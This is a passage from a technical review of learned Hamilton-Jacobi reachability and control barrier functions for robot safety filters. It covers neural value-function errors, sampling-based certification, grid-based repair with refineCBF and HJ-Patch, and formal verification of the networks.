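DeepReach erred on the unsafe side about 370 times as often as on the safe side. Sharpless and colleagues suspect that uniform sampling is the cause, because in many dimensions it rarely produces states near the obstacle and so biases the network towards positive values. Linear supervision reduced the bias, but only the adaptive version reversed it. In the draft's abstract, they promised improvements in "speed and accuracy", but later changed this to "either speed or accuracy". On the quadrotor, the version with the additional input was indeed slower than DeepReach.

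The network's structure can rule out some unsafe errors. In Derajić's dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (October 2026), the network learns only a nonnegative correction, which the program subtracts from a directly computed margin. The resulting value can never label a state inside a represented obstacle as safe, however large the network's error. It can still label a state safe when a collision is unavoidable, as the false function for the braking vehicle does even though it never exceeds the margin p.

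### Reachability Barrier Networks

A safety filter uses the value function's slope as well as its value, but an exact value function can have kinks where the slope is undefined. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, therefore trained a smooth network to approximate a control barrier function. They modified the equation so that the value may fall at a rate of up to γV, as in the usual barrier condition. They also made γ an input to the network, so an operator can make the filter more or less conservative without retraining.

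On a three-dimensional car model, the learned sets overlapped with the grid solution by about 97 to 98%. They wrongly included between 1.8% and 2.5% of points and wrongly excluded between 0.2% and 0.6%, so the errors were again mostly on the unsafe side.

The larger test was a nine-dimensional problem in which three cars had to avoid one another. Training the network took about seven hours. When the network's own safe control steered the cars in simulation, no state labelled safe led to a collision. When a goal-seeking controller steered through the safety filter, such collisions occurred in 0.8% of trials with γ = 0 and 2.2% with γ = 1. An established type of learned barrier function had rates of 28 to 31% in the same test.

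Kim and colleagues then ran the filter on three small wheeled robots for five minutes at each setting of γ. The robots collided once with γ at 0, twice at 0.5 and nine times at 1. Four of those nine collisions happened within the region they had trained the network on. Without a filter, the robots collided 37 times in five minutes.

The original guarantee is already weakened in two ways, because the car models include no disturbance and the nine-dimensional network covers only a one-second horizon. A short horizon is sufficient if the safe set stops changing within it. Otherwise, the value function classifies some unsafe states as safe. With δ = 0.3, for example, the braking vehicle travelling at 2 m/s covers 1.65 m in the first second. If it starts two metres from the wall, a one-second value function gives +0.35 m, which counts as safe, although the vehicle needs 2.86 m to stop.

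### What random sampling can establish

To check a learned set, engineers can use the random-sampling test that Wang and colleagues describe. If more than a fraction ε of the set were unsafe, the chance that N independent samples all proved safe under the learned controller would be less than (1 − ε)^N. Requiring

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

therefore bounds the failure rate by ε with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 13,809 samples. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number only to 36,823, but reducing ε tenfold requires about ten times as many. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, which is why the method works where grids fail.

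A learned set will usually fail such a test, so the engineer needs a way to shrink it. Conformal prediction does this by measuring how much the network overestimates the margin at each sampled state and ranking these errors. If new states come from the same distribution, a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Subtracting the largest observed error from the network's value shrinks the set by making its threshold stricter. The chance that more than a fraction ε of new states have a larger error is at most (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as before. The engineer can also subtract a smaller error and accept that some sampled states exceed it, which leaves a larger set but requires more samples for the same assurance.

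How much of the set remains depends on the worst errors. Feng and colleagues used ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. For their drone, none of DeepReach's set remained, while the version guided by model predictive control kept a set covering 24.62% of the state space, close to the true 26.22%. Guidance raised the certified share from 71% to 94% for a 13-dimensional quadrotor, from 38% to 97% for a 40-dimensional system, and from zero to 76% for the racing car. Kim and colleagues calibrated their nine-dimensional network with three million simulations. The corrected sets produced no collisions in the simulated trials, but with the filter, the share of trials in which the network wrongly labelled a safe state unsafe rose from zero to between 7% and 16%.

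These percentages describe volume, and an unsafe region can be small in volume yet large in every direction. In ten dimensions, a box that covers half the range of each variable contains only 0.098% of the volume. If the certified set filled the whole state space, every state in that box could be unsafe without violating an ε of 0.1%. A robot also doesn't visit states uniformly. A controller that pushes against its safety filter spends much of its time at the edge of the set, where errors in the value matter most. Lee, Lee and colleagues reported in *Contract2Reach* (November 2026) that volume-based measures can miss errors at the boundary, and that residual-trained networks remain sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

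The assurance also applies only to the controller used in the simulations. Kim and colleagues calibrated their set with the learned safe control, but a filter let another controller steer the robots most of the time. Adding wind would make the test harder to interpret, because the simulations would test the set only against the wind they include. To cover the worst case, the engineer would need the worst disturbance for every state, and a learned disturbance may be too weak, as in the 2018 method.

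If the wind bound changes in flight, there is no time to retrain the network for hours, whereas the 2021 method needed only minutes for its update. Kim and colleagues point to earlier work in which the network takes the disturbance bound as an extra input. A robot with such a network could switch to a new bound immediately, but the sampled test would have to cover the whole range of bounds in advance.

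## Can a learned safety function be repaired into a guaranteed one?

Sampling tests leave some unsafe states in a learned safe set. Herbert's group proposes to remove them by using the learned function as the initial guess in a reachability computation on a grid. The first warm-start theorem shows that the converged result is conservative for any initial guess. A good guess may also make the correction faster.

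### Refining the whole grid

Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, introduced an algorithm called refineCBF. The computer evaluates a candidate function h at every grid point and lowers it to the margin ℓ wherever it is higher. It then repeats this update, where Δ is a short time step:

new h(x) = min { ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ · max over u, min over d, of ∇h · f(x, u, d) }

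The value rises where the best control can increase h despite the worst disturbance, and falls where no control can stop h from decreasing.

When the braking vehicle with δ = 0.3 is travelling at 2 m/s three metres from the wall, the true value is +0.14 m. A guess based on δ = 0.5 gives h = p − v², or −1 m, which is too cautious. Under full braking, this h rises at a rate of 0.8 m/s, so the update raises the value. A guess based on δ = 0 gives h = p − v²/2, or +1 m, which is too optimistic. This h falls at a rate of 0.6 m/s even under full braking, so the update lowers the value. Both guesses reach the true value once the solver has stepped back 2.9 seconds, the time the vehicle needs to stop.

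RefineCBF can therefore enlarge a safe set as well as shrink it. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, Tonkens and Herbert started from a barrier function that ignored friction. Because friction helps a car slow down, this function was safe but too cautious. With the refined function, the car kept its desired speed for longer before slowing behind the vehicle ahead. A hand-designed function for a quadrotor was unsafe in some flights and too restrictive in others, and refinement corrected both faults. None of the starting functions in these tests was a neural network.

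Tonkens and Herbert also claimed to prove that each update is at least as safe as the one before, which would let a robot use the function before it converged. In 2026, however, Tonkens and colleagues wrote that the standard algorithm lacks this property, because its safe set can expand to include unsafe states.

The braking vehicle shows how this can happen. Suppose the guess is correct except for a small patch of states, around 2.1 m from the wall at about 2 m/s, that it wrongly labels safe. A vehicle at 2.3 m and 2 m/s cannot stop in time, and the guess correctly labels that state unsafe. But the vehicle enters the patch a tenth of a second later, so once the solver has computed that far backward in time, it labels the state at 2.3 m safe. The collision with the wall enters the calculation only after about 1.6 seconds of backward time, and until then the error can spread to states that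 the guess had labeled correctly.

### Patching only the boundary

RefineCBF updates every grid point, even if the network is wrong in only one corner of the state space. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, updated only suspect states. Their algorithm, HJ-Patch, starts with an active set of grid points near the boundary of the learned safe set, where |h| is below a small threshold. It applies

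new h(x) = h(x) + Δ · min { 0, max over u of ∇h · f(x, u) }

so a value can fall but never rise. HJ-Patch then drops the points whose values did not fall, adds the neighbours of those whose values did, and keeps only points near the current boundary. It stops when no active points remain.

If HJ-Patch converges, it finds the largest control-invariant set inside the learned safe set, so it cannot recover a safe state that the network wrongly labelled unsafe. Control invariance alone also doesn't prevent collisions, because a robot could stay forever inside a region that contains an obstacle the network missed. The 2026 version therefore begins by lowering the learned function to the margin ℓ, as refineCBF does.

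The proof guarantees convergence only in infinite time, so in practice the program ignores very small changes. The result also applies only to the grid points. Between them, the filter interpolates the value and its slopes, and on a coarse grid it may allow a command that takes the robot out of the safe set. Tonkens and colleagues note that adding an artificial disturbance, scaled to the grid spacing, could extend the guarantee to the states between grid points. A coarser grid would need a larger disturbance, which would make the safe set smaller.

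### Failure rates after patching

HJ-Patch worked as the theory predicts on a fine two-dimensional grid. Tonkens and colleagues first used the distance margin as a barrier function for adaptive cruise control, and 14% of 100 simulated trajectories failed. They also distorted a correct value function near its boundary to imitate a learned one, and 51% failed. After patching, no trajectories failed in either test, and HJ-Patch needed less than 2% of the updates that refineCBF made.

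The researchers then trained neural barrier functions for two quadcopter models, one with four dimensions and one with six. They ran each filter with two controllers, a neural network and a conventional linear-quadratic regulator, starting from states that the filter's function labelled safe. The table gives the share of trajectories that became unsafe:

| Model and controller | Learned function | Patched | Full-grid refinement |
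|---|---|---|---|
| 4D, neural | 66.1% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 4D, linear-quadratic | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 6D, neural | 2.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| 6D, linear-quadratic | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

The learned 6D function looked fairly safe with the neural controller, but more than half of the trajectories failed with the other controller. So a low failure rate with one controller was poor evidence about the function itself.

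In four dimensions, HJ-Patch made 7.3 million value updates and refineCBF made 95 million. In six dimensions, HJ-Patch made 16 million and refineCBF made 1.6 billion, a hundred times as many. With 50 grid points per dimension, each added dimension makes the grid 50 times larger, so a hundredfold reduction in updates offsets little more than one extra dimension.

These tests included no disturbance, so wind cannot explain the remaining failures. Tonkens and colleagues attribute them to the grids, which they had kept coarse so that refineCBF could finish. The 6D results support this explanation. Full-grid refinement reduced the share of the grid labelled safe from 4.2% to 2.8%, while patching reduced it only to 3.7%, yet full-grid refinement led to more failures. With the neural controller, it even did worse than the unrepaired network. In theory, a converged warm start cannot overestimate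 safety, so the numerical errors must have been large enough to break the guarantee. Patching probably did better because it replaced less of the network's function with values from the coarse grid.

Patching can flatten the function outside the safe set, which leaves the filter little slope to follow when a vehicle has left the set and needs to return. In the 4D test with the neural controller, the patched function produced about twice as many unsafe trajectories as full-grid refinement, but over six times the share of unsafe states along its trajectories (1.3% against 0.2%).

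### Refining during operation

In 2026, Tonkens and colleagues extended the theory to bounded disturbances and ran the algorithms while robots were moving. They also introduced a variant of refineCBF that contracts the safe set before expanding it. The variant first uses the update that can only lower values, until the remaining set is control-invariant and contains no false-positive states. It then switches to the ordinary update, which can add safe states and keeps the set control-invariant. If the wind bound grows, the motors weaken or a new obstacle appears, the algorithm returns to contraction.

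With this variant, the number of false-positive states never rises from one iteration to the next while conditions stay the same. This property of the function doesn't guarantee the robot's safety, because the robot may already be in one of the remaining false-positive states. If the push rises to 0.5 m/s² when the braking vehicle is three metres from the wall, the vehicle would hit the wall even if a perfect update immediately labelled its state unsafe.

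A robot that was still safe when the wind changed can also crash if the update is slow. On the hardware, the solver made two to five updates per second, each covering 0.1 seconds of backward time. Suppose the braking vehicle is 4.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s when the push rises to 0.5. It needs 4 m to stop, so it must brake within 0.05 seconds. A switching filter that still uses the old function lets it continue until it is 2.86 m from the wall, which is too close to stop. Even to correct the label of a state at 3.9 m, which is already unsafe, the solver must step back 2.8 seconds, which would take between 6 and 14 seconds at these rates.

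Tonkens and colleagues suggest steering the robot towards the nearest state in the current safe set while that set shrinks. They also suggest a stricter filter condition that accounts for the falling values, but the motors may not be strong enough to meet it.

In a simulation of a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles with a short-range sensor, avoiding collisions depended on how quickly the value function was updated. Recomputing it from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary one. HJ-Patch, running on an ordinary processor, avoided collisions in nine of ten runs. In the failed run, according to its logs, there was a delay in sending the updated function to the filter.

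The hardware tests compared refineCBF with a version that received no new information about its surroundings:

- A wheeled robot started from a learned function, and the researchers knocked a block into its path. The adapting version backtracked and reached its goal, while the other hit the block. The outcome was highly consistent across five trials.
- A quadcopter flew round one obstacle and found another hidden behind it. The adapting version avoided the hidden obstacle in all ten trials, updating its function in under two seconds. The other collided every time.
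- A quadcopter flew through a narrow passage with a fan blowing in it, starting from a learned function and using the contract-then-expand variant. It got through in nine of ten trials, and the wind pushed the non-adapting version into the wall every time. The researchers suspect that uneven wind from the fan caused the one failure.

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 26%. The comparison with the non-adapting version shows that ignoring a new obstacle or a fan is dangerous, but that version is a weak baseline. A filter that assumed the fan's wind from the start would have been a harder test, because it would have shown whether adaptation improves on caution.

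These flights were also easier than the task in the 2021 simulations. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers simulated the sensors that detected obstacles and airflow. They had fitted wind bounds for different fan speeds beforehand, so the quadcopter did not have to learn a bound in flight. The quadcopter's model had four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, and treated the tilt angle as an input the controller could set instantly. A desktop computer did the calculations.

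The group has refined safety functions during operation in at most four dimensions. A four-dimensional function can also be computed exactly on a grid, so learning it mainly saves time. A full grid is infeasible for the nine-dimensional problem with three cars, which required a neural network.

### Proving a bound on the network

The alternative is to keep the network and prove how wrong it can be. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, limit the largest residual instead of the average one. If the residual is at most ε₂ at every state and time, and the error at the end time T is at most ε₁, then

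|network(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t)

Subtracting this bound from the network's value gives a conservative safe set. This method would expose the false solution for the braking vehicle, despite its tiny average residual. The residual reaches 1 m/s at the rounded kink, so the error bound would grow by a metre for every second of the horizon. Because the bound grows with the horizon, the method suits short horizons and cannot by itself give a guarantee without a time limit.

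Solanki and colleagues prove that the residual stays below ε₂ by using an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, here over real numbers. It searches the whole continuous region for a state that breaks the limit. If it finds one, the network trains further on nearby points. If it shows that none exists, the bound is proved. Their case study was a two-dimensional system with position and velocity, a one-second horizon and a network of 16 neurons. The solver certified an error of 0.30 after 23 minutes. The smallest error it certified was 0.243, and that check alone took 92 minutes. Further training could not meet the next target, 0.219.

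Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, proved directly, without bounding the error, that the network's safe set meets the constraints and that a control can keep the system inside it. They succeeded on nine control tasks, for models without disturbances. Verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours, and the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe set, which disappeared altogether in some of their experiments, so they added a training penalty to counteract this.

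Newer verifiers compute bounds instead of solving the formulas exactly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe one that computes, for a box of states, a linear function guaranteed to lie below the quantity being checked. If this lower bound is positive throughout the box, the condition holds there. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies a similar technique to barrier functions and verifies larger networks than SMT-based methods can. Linear bounds reduce the computation for each box, but the boxes must still cover the region, and their number can grow exponentially with its dimensions.

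Another approach is to make the condition itself easier to prove. For safety, a network only has to avoid overestimating safety. Choi, Lee, Herbert and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that any smooth function satisfying a certain inequality everywhere is a valid barrier function, even with disturbances. A network trained towards that inequality therefore doesn't have to match one exact solution.

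Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, apply the same idea to the time-dependent value function. Their network can only subtract from the margin ℓ, and training penalises it most where its value is too optimistic for the equation. The training target includes a buffer of ε in the residual, so an error smaller than ε does no harm. If the network achieves the full buffer everywhere, it also tolerates a model error that changes the value's rate of change by up to ε.

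For the braking vehicle at 2 m/s, increasing the push from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s² changes that rate by 0.57 m/s. A buffer of this size would cover the stronger push without retraining but could lower the value by up to 0.57 m for each second of the horizon.

Givens and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to 13 dimensions, including a quadrotor. It misclassified fewer unsafe states and had fewer collisions than DeepReach and a version of DeepReach guided by model predictive control. These results are not a proof in 13 dimensions, because the theorem needs a bound on the residual at every state, and the researchers acknowledge that a finite number of samples can estimate that bound only probabilistically.

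Verifying the network first can also reduce the repair needed on the grid. If a verifier has already shown that some control keeps the value from falling at a boundary state, HJ-Patch can leave that state out of its first active set. It then starts with only the boundary states where the verifier could not show this, although a correction nearby can make a verified state active again.
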